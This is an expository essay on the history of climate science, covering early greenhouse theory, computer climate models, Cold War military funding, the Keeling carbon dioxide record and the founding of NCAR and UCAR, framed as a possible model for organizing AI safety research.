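# How climate science was built into a coordinated global field, and what AI safety could copy

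## What climate science is and what its models do

Climate science is the study of how much heat the Earth keeps, how air and water carry that heat around the planet, and how the resulting pattern changes over decades and centuries. In 1950 it barely existed as an organized activity. By the 1990s it had large computer laboratories on several continents, experiments that scientists from dozens of countries ran together, and a standing body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments. Governments, universities and international scientific bodies built these over about forty years, and for much of that time their main goal was better weather forecasts. This history interests people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, because they too have to judge a danger before it has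 fully arrived.

### Weather and climate

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at a particular place and time. The IPCC's glossary, *Annex I* (2023), defines climate as average weather, or more strictly as the mean and variability of quantities such as temperature, rainfall and wind over a long period. The classical period is thirty years, a convention of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water. For example, rain in Boulder on a particular Thursday is weather, while the number of wet days Boulder usually has in June is part of its climate. The IPCC also uses the word in a wider sense, for the state of the whole climate system, which is made up of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, land and living things.

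Weather and climate predictions differ most in how people can check them. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether a daily forecast was right, and can repeat this check a few hundred times a year. Someone who predicts the climate of the middle of the century has to wait decades for a single result.

### The greenhouse effect and climate sensitivity

Sunlight passes easily through the air and warms the land and sea, which release the energy as infrared (heat) radiation. Water vapor, carbon dioxide and some other gases absorb part of that radiation and send some of it back down, which keeps the surface far warmer than a bare rock at the same distance from the Sun. Carbon dioxide makes up only a few parts in ten thousand of the air, yet adding more strengthens the effect, and scientists took a long time to understand why. *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a history from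 the American Institute of Physics, explains that heat escapes to space from the thin upper layers of the atmosphere. When there is more carbon dioxide, the heat escapes from higher up, where the air is colder and gives off less of it. The planet then takes in more energy than it loses and warms until the two balance again.

It is harder to work out how much the planet will warm. Warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat. Warming also changes clouds, which both trap heat and reflect sunlight. Scientists call these effects feedbacks and summarize the result as climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming, in degrees Celsius, after carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The full warming takes time because the oceans absorb heat slowly, so the surface keeps warming long after the gas stops rising. Doubling is only a reference point, and the concentration could rise further. A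 US panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney produced the first agreed estimate of climate sensitivity in 1979. The basic warming rests on well-understood physics, and feedbacks make its size uncertain but not its direction, according to *CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming* (Anderson, Hawkins and Jones, 2016).

### Why so much rests on models

Climate scientists cannot test the whole climate the way medical researchers test a drug, by giving it to half the patients and withholding it from the rest, because there is no second Earth to compare with ours. The historian Edwards (2011) writes in *History of climate modeling* that the climate system is too large and too slow for experiment, so scientists have always studied it through models. Edwards counts any theory-based representation as a model, from a diagram of the trade winds to a computer program. A committee of the US National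 Academy of Sciences had made much the same point in January 1958, when it reported that no one could shrink the atmosphere, land and ocean to laboratory size. Its report is an appendix to the University Committee on Atmospheric Research's *Preliminary Plans for a National Institute for Atmospheric Research* (1959).

Some experimenters imitated the atmosphere with rotating fluids. They spun bowls of cloudy fluid, and later heated a rotating "dishpan" at the rim and cooled it in the middle to represent the equator and a pole. The fluid formed patterns much like those of the winds, which persuaded early modelers that fairly simple physics could reproduce the broad circulation of the air. But a dishpan has no clouds or carbon dioxide, so it could not be used to study global warming.

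The delay between cause and effect makes the difficulty worse. According to AIP's *Climate Science as a Profession* (2025), nearly all experts agreed by 1980 that dangerous global warming was at least a serious possibility, though none would say how certain it was. If the models were right, the warming would become unmistakable around 2000, too late to prevent damage. Anyone who wanted to act in time therefore had to rely on the models' predictions, and much of the later dispute was about how far to trust them.

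### What a general circulation model is

The main tool for that calculation is the general circulation model (GCM), a computer simulation of the whole atmosphere, later joined to a simulation of the ocean. It divides the air into a grid of boxes, side by side over the globe and stacked in layers. In one model of the early 1960s, a box in the middle latitudes covered an area about the size of France. The computer stores the temperature, pressure, wind and moisture for each box. The model's equations express Newton's laws of motion, the conservation of mass and energy, and the way a gas responds to pressure and heat. The program uses them to calculate how much air, heat and moisture will pass between neighboring boxes over the next few minutes, then updates all the boxes and repeats the process until it has covered decades of simulated time. The modeler averages the whole run to get the model's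 climate, much as a climatologist averages weather records. The individual days in the run are not forecasts of real days.

A thundercloud is far smaller than any of these boxes, so the equations on the grid can't represent it. Modelers instead use a parameterization, a simplified formula that stands in for processes too small for the grid. A cloud formula might use a box's average temperature and humidity to estimate how much of the box is cloudy. Wind friction against the ground and heat exchange between sea and air need similar formulas. Edwards considers parameterization the most difficult part of climate modeling and the source of much scientific and political controversy. It is also a large part of why models disagree. Two groups can start with the same laws of motion, choose different cloud formulas, and get different climate sensitivities.

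A scientist can use a GCM to simulate the climate with today's carbon dioxide and again with twice as much, then compare the two, an experiment that can't be run on the real planet. Whether the result holds for the Earth depends on how good the model is. Modelers test this by comparing the model's averages with observed ones and by trying to reproduce a climate very unlike the present. In a project that began in the late 1970s, modelers worked for years with specialists who reconstruct past climates from fossil pollen, and eventually produced a good simulation of the warm period 8,000 years ago.

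Modelers also test their models against the twentieth-century temperature record. Edwards describes a comparison from the IPCC's 2007 report in which 14 models that included both natural causes and human ones, such as greenhouse gases, followed the observed temperature reasonably well on average. When modelers removed the human causes, every run had diverged from the record by 1980. This is strong evidence, but weaker than a successful forecast, because the modelers already knew the temperature record.

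### The starting point around 1950

In the mid-twentieth century hardly anyone worked this way. Climatologists mostly compiled regional statistics for farmers planning their crops and for engineers who needed to know how large a flood a dam must withstand. An advisory group reported in 1953 that climatology at the US Weather Bureau was "exclusively a data collection and tabulation business." Climatologists assumed that the climate would stay as it had been, which sometimes led to serious errors. AIP recounts that firms building dams in central Africa in the 1950s asked climatologists for the largest flood to expect, and then had "fifty-year floods" in each of the next three years. Even so, a 1968 climatology textbook stated that it did not specifically cover climatic change.

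Weather forecasting was a craft in which forecasters compared the day's map with an atlas of similar past maps, or relied on rules of thumb and experience. One expert admitted in 1957 that forecasts for the next 24 hours had barely improved in 30 or 40 years. A shrewd amateur could predict rain about as well as someone with a doctorate, and most of the Weather Bureau's professionals had no college degree. The Academy's committee traced this to a split between science and the forecasting services that began in the late nineteenth century. In the United States, the split had reduced the meteorologist's work "almost to the status of a trade."

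The committee wanted more money for research, so it had reason to exaggerate, but the numbers support its bleak account. Only seven American schools offered a doctorate in meteorology. About 10 to 15 people a year earned one, according to the US National Academies' *The Changing Context for Atmospheric Science*, compared with an average of 84 a year in the late 1970s and 133 in the late 1990s. When university departments planned a national research institute in 1958, they consulted about 150 scientists and estimated that this was perhaps half of everyone doing basic research on the atmosphere in the country.

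Very few people studied carbon dioxide, and only as a side interest. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by 5 to 6 degrees. He was trying to explain the ice ages. He guessed that industry would take about three thousand years to cause a doubling, and he didn't think a warmer Sweden would be a bad thing. A few years later another Swede, Knut Ångström, had an assistant pass infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide and then remove a third of the gas. The amount of radiation that got through hardly changed, so Ångström concluded that a little carbon dioxide already blocked all the radiation it could. Water vapor also seemed to block the same rays. Both objections to Arrhenius's result depended on treating the atmosphere as a single slab, like the gas in the tube, and missed what happens in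 the thin, dry upper layers, so a laboratory experiment on one part of the system misled people about the whole.

Guy Stewart Callendar, an English engineer and an expert on steam, took up the idea again in 1938, apparently as a hobby. Callendar gathered old measurements and argued that carbon dioxide had risen by about a tenth in a century, that the world had warmed, and that the added carbon dioxide explained the warming. Callendar estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would add 2 degrees. Most meteorologists were unconvinced, and AIP concedes that they reasoned well enough. The old measurements were unreliable, and Callendar's calculations left out the heat that rising air carries upward and any change in clouds. Later work showed that most of the warming up to 1940 was natural.

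Yet most scientists wrongly rejected the carbon dioxide theory. The American Meteorological Society's *Compendium of Meteorology*, a standard reference work of 1951, said they had abandoned it because water vapor already absorbed the radiation that carbon dioxide would. Weart writes in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* that for more than fifty years after Arrhenius, "almost nothing of value was learned about global warming." That slightly understates what was done. Arrhenius had answered Ångström at length, and largely correctly, but other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood his paper. In 1931 E. O. Hulburt, a physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 4 degrees of warming, but he published the result in a physics journal that few meteorologists read. Good answers were in print, but no group of people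 had the job of finding, checking and building on them.

### What makes a field

A "field" here means a group of researchers who share a set of problems, tools, a way to train newcomers, a source of money, and a way to reach findings they all accept. Climate research in 1950 was weak in all of these. An astrophysicist who studied the Sun's output, a geochemist who tracked radioactive carbon and a meteorologist who studied the winds might each work on climate change for a year or so and then go back to other work, often without knowing that the others existed. As late as 1961, one expert complained that standards differed so much between the sciences that people could hardly compare results.

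A field in this sense need not be an academic discipline, and climate science never quite became one. According to AIP, it did not develop the usual landmarks, such as university departments and a scientific society with the subject in its name, and people kept training and working as meteorologists or oceanographers. It also stayed small for a long time. In the mid-1970s it would have been hard to find a hundred able scientists working steadily on climate change, and in the 1980s there were probably a few hundred worldwide. Stephen Schneider later said he founded the journal *Climatic Change* in 1977 "to spite my institute director," who had warned that work across disciplines would be bad for a career.

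A series of institutions held these people together. Most of the dates that follow come from Edwards and from *The International Council for Science and Climate Change* (2015). In the latter, the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, describes its own role.

- **1955:** The US Weather Bureau opens a research section to model the circulation of the atmosphere. It later becomes the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), at Princeton from 1968.
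- **1957–58:** Scientists from more than 60 countries make coordinated observations in the International Geophysical Year, which also pays for the start of Charles David Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements in Hawaii.
- **1960:** The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) opens in Boulder, Colorado, under a consortium of universities.
- **1967:** The WMO and ICSU begin the Global Atmospheric Research Program (GARP), with the aim of forecasting weather more than two weeks ahead.
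- **1979:** The Charney panel reports in the United States, and a World Climate Conference in Geneva calls for a separate climate program.
- **1980:** The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) starts work as GARP's successor.
- **1988:** The WMO and the United Nations Environment Programme found the IPCC.
- **1989:** Modeling groups begin to run identical experiments with their atmospheric models. In the 1990s the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) extends this to models that include the ocean.
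- **1990:** The IPCC publishes its first assessment, a structured expert judgment of what the evidence supports, written for people who must decide.

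## Military funding of atmospheric science, 1945 to the mid-1960s

After the Second World War, the US armed forces became a major funder of atmospheric research. Officers had seen meteorologists supply forecasts for bombing raids and the Normandy landings. The main weapons of the early Cold War were long-range aircraft, submarines and guided missiles, which travelled through air or water that scientists understood poorly. As the Cold War began, only physics received more military and government money than the earth sciences, according to Doel's *Cold War and Earth Sciences* (2024), a review of historians' work on the subject.

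### What the armed forces wanted and paid for

The services wanted better forecasts, but they also had other reasons to study the atmosphere. In 1948 the Weather Bureau set up a group to help the Atomic Energy Commission track fallout from bomb tests. Designers of heat-seeking missiles needed to know how infrared radiation passes through air. In 1947 a secret Pentagon briefing covered polar melting as a security concern, since a warmer Arctic would help Soviet shipping and farming. Most experts at the time thought the melting was a natural fluctuation.

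The Navy also paid for research with no obvious use. *Government* (American Institute of Physics, 2026) reports that many climate-related papers from the late 1940s to the 1960s carried a footnote thanking the Navy's Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946. Some officers had concluded from radar and the atomic bomb that nobody could predict which basic research would matter next. They also wanted the prestige of famous discoveries, and good relations with scientists they could call on in an emergency.

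Historians can only roughly estimate the military's share of research funding. The American Institute of Physics estimates that about half the support for almost all American non-military research in this period was tied, at least indirectly, to Cold War military demands. The rest came from university salaries, foundations and companies. Federal money for meteorological research grew sixfold after inflation between 1958 and 1967, then barely kept ahead of inflation for two decades. Much of that growth was civilian. After the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed the public in 1957, Congress gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) far more money, and during the 1960s the NSF took over funding for much of the basic climate research that the armed services had supported. The NSF also paid for the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), which grew out of a Committee on Meteorology that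 the National Academy of Sciences appointed in 1956.

Military funding helped the physicist Gilbert Plass study how carbon dioxide affects climate, a question that, according to the American Institute of Physics, the military "had never thought to ask." At Johns Hopkins University, Plass did calculations alongside a Navy-funded group that measured how pressure and temperature change the absorption of infrared radiation. In his general reading he came across the discredited idea that carbon dioxide had caused the ice ages, and he began to calculate the gas's effect as a sideline, later using a computer at the University of Michigan, again on Navy funds. He then took a job on weapons problems at Lockheed, the aircraft company, and wrote up his greenhouse results in the evenings. They were published in 1956 and did much to revive the theory, which meteorologists had dropped.

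### The Princeton project and the ENIAC forecast

The computer forecast was the most important thing the military paid for. In 1922, before electronic computers existed, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a method for calculating the weather in each box of a grid, but his own trial took six weeks to calculate six hours of weather, and it failed. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had been simulating nuclear explosions, saw that weather posed the same kind of fluid physics problem. *A Brief History of Atmospheric General Circulation Modeling* (Edwards, 2000) describes von Neumann as a committed anti-Communist who hoped that modeling the weather would lead to controlling it, for example by causing a drought to ruin Soviet harvests.

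In May 1946 von Neumann's Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton won Navy funding for a Meteorology Project. The Weather Bureau and the Air Force also contributed. Jule Charney, who would chair the panel on climate sensitivity three decades later, came to lead the project.

The group could not simply put Richardson's equations on a machine. Those equations also describe fast ripples called gravity waves, which hardly matter for the weather. A calculation of this kind becomes unstable if the fastest wave can cross more than about one grid box in a single time step, so the ripples would have forced steps too short for any computer of the day. Charney derived a simplified system with the ripples removed. For the first trial the group simplified further still, to a single equation for air flowing horizontally:

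d(ζ + f)/dt = 0

Here ζ is the spin of a parcel of air relative to the ground, and f is the spin it gets from the Earth's rotation, which grows from zero at the equator to a maximum at the North Pole. In the equation, the sum ζ + f stays constant as the parcel moves. Air drifting north gains f, so it must lose ζ, which makes it curve clockwise, back toward the south. This is enough to produce the large waves in the winds a few kilometers up. The equation leaves out heating, moisture and changes in wind with height, and most meteorologists thought it too crude to forecast anything.

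The Institute's own computer was late, so the chief of the Weather Bureau arranged for the group to use ENIAC, a 30-ton machine at the Army's ballistics laboratory in Aberdeen, Maryland. According to *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch 2008), five meteorologists arrived in March 1950 and worked for 33 days and nights, with only brief interruptions, on a computer that typically broke down every few hours. They took values from the Weather Bureau's hand-drawn pressure maps for the level with about half the atmosphere's mass below it, using 304 points that were 736 kilometers apart at the Pole and closer together farther south. From these values the machine calculated how the winds would move the air's spin, converted the result into a pressure map for a few hours later, and repeated the process until it had a 24-hour forecast. The team punched about 100,000 cards.

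The team made four one-day forecasts, all for days in early 1949. Each took about 24 hours to compute, so the machine could just keep pace with the weather if nothing failed. The team judged the results by eye and called the first one "uniformly poor" because it moved a deep storm over the United States too slowly and distorted its shape. Lynch later reran all four with modern reconstructions of the 1949 weather and compared them with persistence, a forecast that tomorrow's map will look like today's. Only one of the four clearly had smaller typical errors than persistence. Three were much better than persistence, and the fourth was about equal, on a score that measures how well a forecast captures the slopes in the pressure pattern, which drive the wind. The forecasts got the shape of the flow roughly right but its level wrong. They were useless as practical forecasts, but they came from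 one equation that most of the profession had dismissed, and Charney admitted that the group was surprised they were as good as they were.

Progress was then quick. In 1954, Bruce Gilchrist of the Princeton group reported in the Office of Naval Research's magazine, *Research Reviews*, on models that used pressure at two or three levels of the atmosphere instead of one. The group tested them on a violent storm of November 1950 that ordinary forecasters had missed. Accuracy at the storm's peak rose with the number of levels, and the three-level forecast took 48 minutes on the Institute's new computer. Gilchrist was writing for the sponsor and had results from only three storms, though he acknowledged that a much longer series of tests was needed.

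Von Neumann and Charney persuaded the Weather Bureau, the Air Force and the Navy to share a forecasting office, the Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit, which opened in Suitland, Maryland, in 1954. The three had already funded the research jointly, but Harper (2004) points out in *From ad hoc committee to (almost) operational NWP* that running forecasts together took much more cooperation. The unit began routine forecasts in May 1955, five months after the Swedish air force's weather service.

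The multi-level models had succeeded with the selected storms but did badly in daily use, so the forecasters went back to the single-level equation, which gave useful guidance for almost a decade. Computer forecasts took more than ten years to become more accurate than human forecasters. The services kept supporting the work during that time, though few sponsors would have waited so long for a product that was no better than the old one. Their support gave meteorologists a large computing operation with steady work. Von Neumann also used the momentum to get the Weather Bureau to open its research section on the general circulation in 1955.

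### Weather control as a selling point

Part of that patience came from a hope that forecasting would lead to control of the weather. In 1946 scientists at General Electric, led by the Nobel laureate Irving Langmuir, found that dry ice could alter clouds. They soon found that silver iodide smoke, whose particles give water something to freeze or condense on, could do the same. Seeding did affect individual clouds, but Langmuir claimed much more. In 1947 the team and the military seeded a hurricane to try to divert it, and it veered ashore and devastated Savannah, Georgia. Natural winds had steered it there, according to the Science History Institute's *Manufacturing Weather*, yet Langmuir kept claiming he could control hurricanes and proposed seeding the whole Pacific basin.

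In a 1955 article in *Fortune*, von Neumann suggested that a thin layer of colored material spread over ice could melt it and change the local climate, and he foresaw forms of climatic warfare perhaps more dangerous than nuclear war. Nobody could tell how the atmosphere would respond to such an intervention, so computer models were needed first. Edward Teller, the nuclear weapons designer, approved a circulation model at the Livermore laboratory for similar reasons.

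Funding for weather modification continued for a quarter of a century. A presidential committee took up the subject in 1953, Congress paid for more rainmaking research from 1958, and by the early 1970s the government was spending over $20 million a year. The American Institute of Physics's *Climate Modification Schemes* explains that large field trials never gave convincing results, partly because nobody could say what a seeded cloud would have done if left alone. Many academic meteorologists came to despise the subject. The Defense Department secretly seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to bog down North Vietnamese supply lines, and gave up in 1972 without success. The public learned the full story in 1974. By 1975 the government had cut its weather modification budget sharply, and a 1976 international convention banned hostile use of such techniques. Fleming's *The pathological history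 of weather and climate modification* describes how promising discoveries quickly gave way to unsupportable claims by "cold warriors" and commercial rainmakers.

### The International Geophysical Year and Keeling's record

The International Geophysical Year of 1957 and 1958 was a civilian project with military ties, involving about 60,000 scientists from 67 nations. Its American architect, the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner, had written a secret supplement to a 1950 State Department study, explaining how science attachés could help gather intelligence. Satellites launched in the name of geophysics were meant mainly for spying. The organizers concentrated heavily on the polar regions, which also interested military planners, and the US Navy carried the scientists to Antarctica. China withdrew after covert American political interference. Rival governments still shared data on a scale nobody had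 tried before, and recent historians mostly stress the cooperation.

Carbon dioxide was a very small item in this program. In early 1956 the oceanographer Roger Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess persuaded the American committee to set aside a little money for measuring it. Revelle hired Charles David Keeling, a young geochemist who had found that air in remote parts of California always contained nearly the same amount of the gas. Scandinavian scientists had been measuring it at 15 stations among farms and factories, where the readings varied so much that one expert called the task almost hopeless. Keeling wanted continuous infrared analyzers, which most of his seniors thought too expensive, but Harry Wexler, a senior Weather Bureau official, found the money. The instruments went to Antarctica and to a new observatory on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa, where the military had helped build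 the road.

The money was nearly gone by November 1958. Suess then asked Revelle to give Keeling about $10,000 meant for Suess's own work on radioactive carbon, and asked the Atomic Energy Commission to make up the difference. The American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024) notes that agencies then trusted scientists to move funds around. An NSF grant followed. In 1960, with two years of Antarctic data, Keeling published the first solid evidence that carbon dioxide in the air was rising.

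Congress then cut the budget. The Weather Bureau had to stop paying for research that did not directly serve forecasting, and Keeling gave up the continuous Antarctic measurements. The staff at Mauna Loa heard that the observatory would probably close. In the spring of 1964 the analyzer there broke down, leaving a gap still visible in the graph. Keeling and his allies managed to get enough money from the NSF to continue, but its officials wanted new ideas and told him they would not support "routine monitoring" forever.

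The record came close to ending several more times. In 1981 the Reagan administration planned to end the Department of Energy's support, but dropped the plan after a congressional hearing led by Al Gore. Scientific American reported in *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* that Keeling's son Ralph, who took over the work, received about $700,000 a year from two agencies until the NSF stopped paying around 2010, and then had to manage on about half that. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography, where the program is based, now names the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences as its main supporter.

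### Did the patrons distort the science?

Historians have argued since the 1980s about how military funding affected research. Paul Forman argued in 1987 that it caused physics to undergo "a qualitative change in its purpose and character" and drew most physicists into the search for better weapons. Daniel Kevles replied that "physics is what physicists do." In his view, no science has a natural course from which a patron could divert it, because every patron affects what people study. Doel reports that John Krige criticizes Forman for equating funding with control, and Kevles for leaving historians no way to ask what was peculiar about the Cold War state.

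Historians of the earth sciences have had the same dispute. Kai-Henrik Barth argues that seismologists kept control of their field despite receiving huge sums for detecting bomb tests. Michael Dennis answers that seismology had always served practical ends, so there was no pure field to distort. In a 2021 book, Naomi Oreskes examines what Navy-funded oceanography left unstudied and concludes that the funding created lasting "domains of ignorance" alongside real knowledge. Doel, quoted in Distillations, writes that military needs helped some environmental sciences and "decreased opportunities in others."

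The ENIAC forecast fits Kevles's account better than Forman's. Meteorologists had wanted to calculate the weather since Richardson's time, the military paid for the attempt, and the group published its method and results. Von Neumann is harder to fit into either account, because he was raising money from a security establishment of which he was a leading member. In his case it makes little sense to ask who was using whom.

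Forman's case is strongest on weather modification, where the hope of a weapon kept weak claims funded long after field trials should have discouraged it. But farmers, commercial rainmakers and Congress wanted rain too, so the military was not solely to blame. Scientists also learned to use military fears to get funding. Around 1970, a group at the RAND Corporation, a defense think tank, lost its civilian funding for a climate model. The Pentagon's research agency then gave it millions of dollars, under the code name NILE BLUE, on the grounds that the Soviets might try to engineer the climate. The work produced nothing of obvious military value, but other climate scientists found it useful.

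Oreskes's argument best explains why carbon dioxide was neglected. Warming was expected to take centuries, so studying it was no part of anyone's mission, although no officer forbade it. The research therefore depended on Plass working in the evenings and on Suess's spare $10,000. Civilian funding did not solve the problem. Keeling's worst trouble in the 1960s came from Congress, the Weather Bureau and the NSF, whose preference for striking new results suited most of science but not a measurement that had to be repeated for decades.

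## The National Center for Atmospheric Research and its university consortium

Grants like Keeling's paid for one project at a time, and a sponsor could end them in any budget year. By the late 1950s leading American meteorologists wanted a more permanent institution, a national laboratory with aircraft and computers that no single university could afford. It opened in 1960 as NCAR, in Boulder, Colorado. The federal government pays for most of it, and a consortium of universities, the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), runs it. In December 2025, after UCAR had run NCAR for 65 years, the White House announced that it would break NCAR up.

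### The Committee on Meteorology

In April 1956 the National Academy of Sciences set up a Committee on Meteorology to recommend ways to "increase our understanding and control of the atmosphere." Its chairmen were Lloyd Berkner, the architect of the International Geophysical Year, and the meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby. Jule Charney, John von Neumann and Edward Teller were also members. Rossby and von Neumann died in 1957, before the committee finished. The fullest account of what followed the committee's creation is *The University Corporation and The National Center for Atmospheric Research* (Hallgren, 1974), a history commissioned by UCAR's board.

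The committee's interim report of January 1958 found that meteorology had too few trained people and too little steady funding. Nine in ten working meteorologists were government employees. Meteorology had the smallest share of people with doctorates of any major science, and the largest share with no degree. Research support was scattered over small projects, and government funding often harmed basic research. The committee wanted 50 to 100 percent more money for basic research and a national institute that a corporation of universities would run under contract to the NSF.

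The heads of ten meteorology departments met in Los Angeles a month later and formed the University Committee on Atmospheric Research, with Henry Houghton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as chairman. By June it had members from 14 universities. Houghton first wrote to departments to ask what they needed. Fifteen replied that they wanted 20 to 40 percent more money immediately and much more later. The committee then held a series of small planning conferences, where about six scientists usually spent two days discussing one subject, such as cloud physics or atmospheric chemistry. The often-repeated statement that the founders surveyed 150 researchers comes from these conferences.

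### The Blue Book

The result was a 300-page plan of February 1959, which people came to call the Blue Book after its cover. UCAR's *The Blue Book that started it all* (2010) reprints its four reasons for a national institute:

1. The basic problems of the atmosphere are global, and research on them has to be on a similar scale.
2. Such research needs facilities and technical help beyond what an individual university can properly have.
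3. The problems are hard enough to need the best people from several disciplines, working together in larger numbers than a university department could manage.
4. An institute could keep research and education together without unbalancing the universities' own programs.

The plan called for about 108 research scientists, half of them trained in the earth sciences and the rest in physics, mathematics and chemistry. Another 44 people would staff a computing laboratory. The institute would have nine instrumented aircraft, radars, workshops and a library. Hallgren gives the cost as $50 million over the first five years and $13 million a year after that.

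These were large numbers for a field with so few trained researchers.

### The fear that a center would drain the universities

The founders knew that the institute might draw people away from the universities, but they endorsed it at a planning conference in January 1958. Only Columbus Iselin of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution objected, because he thought it unwise to push ahead so soon. But when a draft put the staff at 300 after five years, Houghton and Morris Neiburger of the University of California, Los Angeles, protested that this would strip the universities of meteorologists. Horace Byers of the University of Chicago cut the figure to 200 and pointed out that many of these people would be engineers, technicians and computer staff. The Blue Book made a similar argument when it divided its scientists among four disciplines.

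The universities also feared losing grants. In July 1958 Houghton asked the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce not to put all their atmospheric research money into the new institute. They assured him that, in principle, their departments would keep supporting all types of research institutions. Houghton also told the universities that the NSF was willing to pay for more research on their own campuses. None of this was binding, but it persuaded the universities to sign.

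The NSF's governing body, the National Science Board, was harder to persuade. In September 1959 it approved up to $500,000 for a small group to plan and coordinate research, but it did not foresee a central institute. The founders rewrote their proposal to put more weight on a research program and less on large facilities, though they kept the center. They also changed the center's name from "National Institute" to "University Center" to make it easier for the board to accept.

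The worry about staff was partly right. Some department heads were displeased when NCAR began hiring in 1961. In return, NCAR offered a program in 1965 that would let its scientists hold three-year professorships at universities. Each scientist would spend at least one full semester on campus, and NCAR would pay half the salary for that time.

### A corporation of universities

UCAR began in 1959, although a page from its archives gives the year as 1960. The same page lists a 1959 certificate of incorporation, which Houghton and his colleagues filed in Dover, Delaware, on March 16, according to Hallgren's history. The trustees first met on April 2. In 1960, UCAR signed its first contract with the NSF, on June 20, and the University of Washington became the fourteenth member.

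UCAR is a nonprofit corporation whose members are universities. At first, each university sent two trustees to the board, a scientist and an administrator, so that both the center's future users and the people who ran university budgets had a vote. The board could add up to five trustees from outside. A smaller executive committee acted between meetings, and a director ran daily business. The NSF supplied the money under a contract, while UCAR employed the staff and managed the research.

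UCAR's founders had similar organizations to learn from, so Hallgren's claim that a corporation made up of universities was a unique structure for 1959 seems too strong. UCAR's lawyer visited Brookhaven National Laboratory, which another university consortium ran, to see how it handled taxes and personnel. UCAR also took its staff rules partly from a consortium of astronomy departments.

The universities had to bargain with the NSF for control. UCAR's trustees complained that the first draft of the contract reduced UCAR to an adviser, and the NSF removed most of what they disliked. But the NSF insisted on owning the site above Boulder, saying it would otherwise be far harder to get construction money from Congress. Colorado's legislature voted $250,000 to buy the site for the NSF. Under the transfer terms, the land would return to the state if it was used for anything other than atmospheric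 research by UCAR and NCAR.

### Walter Orr Roberts and the move toward a research staff

UCAR's first choice for director was the physicist James Van Allen, who turned the job down. The search committee then approached Walter Orr Roberts, an astronomer who had studied the Sun's outer atmosphere from the Colorado mountains since 1940. Roberts ran the High Altitude Observatory, which had begun as a Harvard station and later came under the University of Colorado. Some of his views conflicted with UCAR's, and the executive committee sent colleagues to find out whether those views "can be altered."

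They met on March 29, 1960, and largely agreed. Both sides wanted a strong laboratory with its own research programs and a permanent staff. Under the universities' first plan, from June 1958, most of the scientists would have been temporary. The founders had argued from the start about whether they were building shared facilities or a "think tank" like von Neumann's institute in Princeton. By hiring Roberts, they moved somewhat toward the think tank, but they kept the shared facilities in the plan.

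Roberts wanted to stay in Boulder, and he wanted UCAR to absorb the observatory. UCAR had been considering four broad regions, one of which included eastern Colorado, but after appointing Roberts it examined sites only around Boulder. The observatory brought 58 people, 14 of them scientists with doctorates, so NCAR had a working research program before it had a building. NCAR therefore started with a large group of solar astronomers, although it was a center for weather research.

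The lawyers found it easiest to merge UCAR into the observatory, rather than the reverse, because the observatory was already a tax-exempt Colorado corporation with gifts and contracts that would have been awkward to transfer. At the end of 1961 the observatory took UCAR's name and bylaws and received its assets, and the original UCAR, a Delaware corporation, dissolved.

### NCAR by 1965

NCAR grew more slowly than the Blue Book had planned. It asked for $9 million for the 1963 fiscal year and got $5 million. For 1964 it asked for $11 million and got $9 million, including construction money. For 1965 it asked for nearly $25 million, of which $11.3 million was for a computer, and got $7.8 million. In total it received $21.8 million over the three years, while the Blue Book had assumed $50 million over the first five.

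NCAR needed outside users to justify a powerful computer. In 1962 its advisers recommended the new Control Data 6600, which they expected to be about five times faster than IBM's best machine. A White House advisory panel concluded in 1963 that NCAR did not yet have enough computing expertise to justify a 6600 unless outside scientists used it too. NCAR first leased a smaller computer and opened it to university users, then installed a leased 6600 in May 1966. By then its scientists were studying cloud physics, trace gases and the general circulation of the atmosphere, for which they were building their own climate model.

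Other shared facilities came sooner. A balloon station in Palestine, Texas, launched 83 flights in its first full year, 68 of them for science. NCAR leased research aircraft after discovering in 1964 that federal rules on buying planes with NSF money also covered renting them. UCAR kept the first plane flying with $28,587 from a small reserve it had built up from its management fee.

Before its permanent laboratory opened, the center worked in rented space at the University of Colorado, where one building held about 150 people. Most early visitors stayed for a summer or less. A new program for recent doctoral graduates made three appointments in 1964, five for the next academic year and ten for the year after. I. M. Pei designed the laboratory, and most of the staff moved in in the fall of 1966.

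In 1959 UCAR's trustees limited membership to 14 universities to keep management small, arguing that anyone could use the facilities. By 1962 about ten more universities wanted to join, partly for the prestige. The trustees then opened membership to any university with a serious doctoral program in the field, and they created a separate council in which every member was represented. UCAR had 21 members by April 1965 and 30 by 1970, according to its history *A center is born* (2010).

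The new council soon reopened the old argument about what NCAR was for. In 1966 one of its committees reported that the center should aim mainly for major research achievements and that its facilities should primarily serve its own scientists. Roberts and several council members pointed out that NCAR was supposed to raise the level of the whole field and respond to the universities' needs. The committee replied that strong research in Boulder was the best way to help the universities. It also complained, applying the Blue Book's own test, that NCAR had been slow to start anything a university could not do alone.

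### The attempt to break NCAR up

Sixty years later UCAR had 129 member universities. One of NCAR's most important facilities was a supercomputing center in Cheyenne, Wyoming, which opened in 2012. In the year before a dispute over the center went to court, 3,752 researchers from more than 400 institutions used it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes in detail how the government tried to take the center away.

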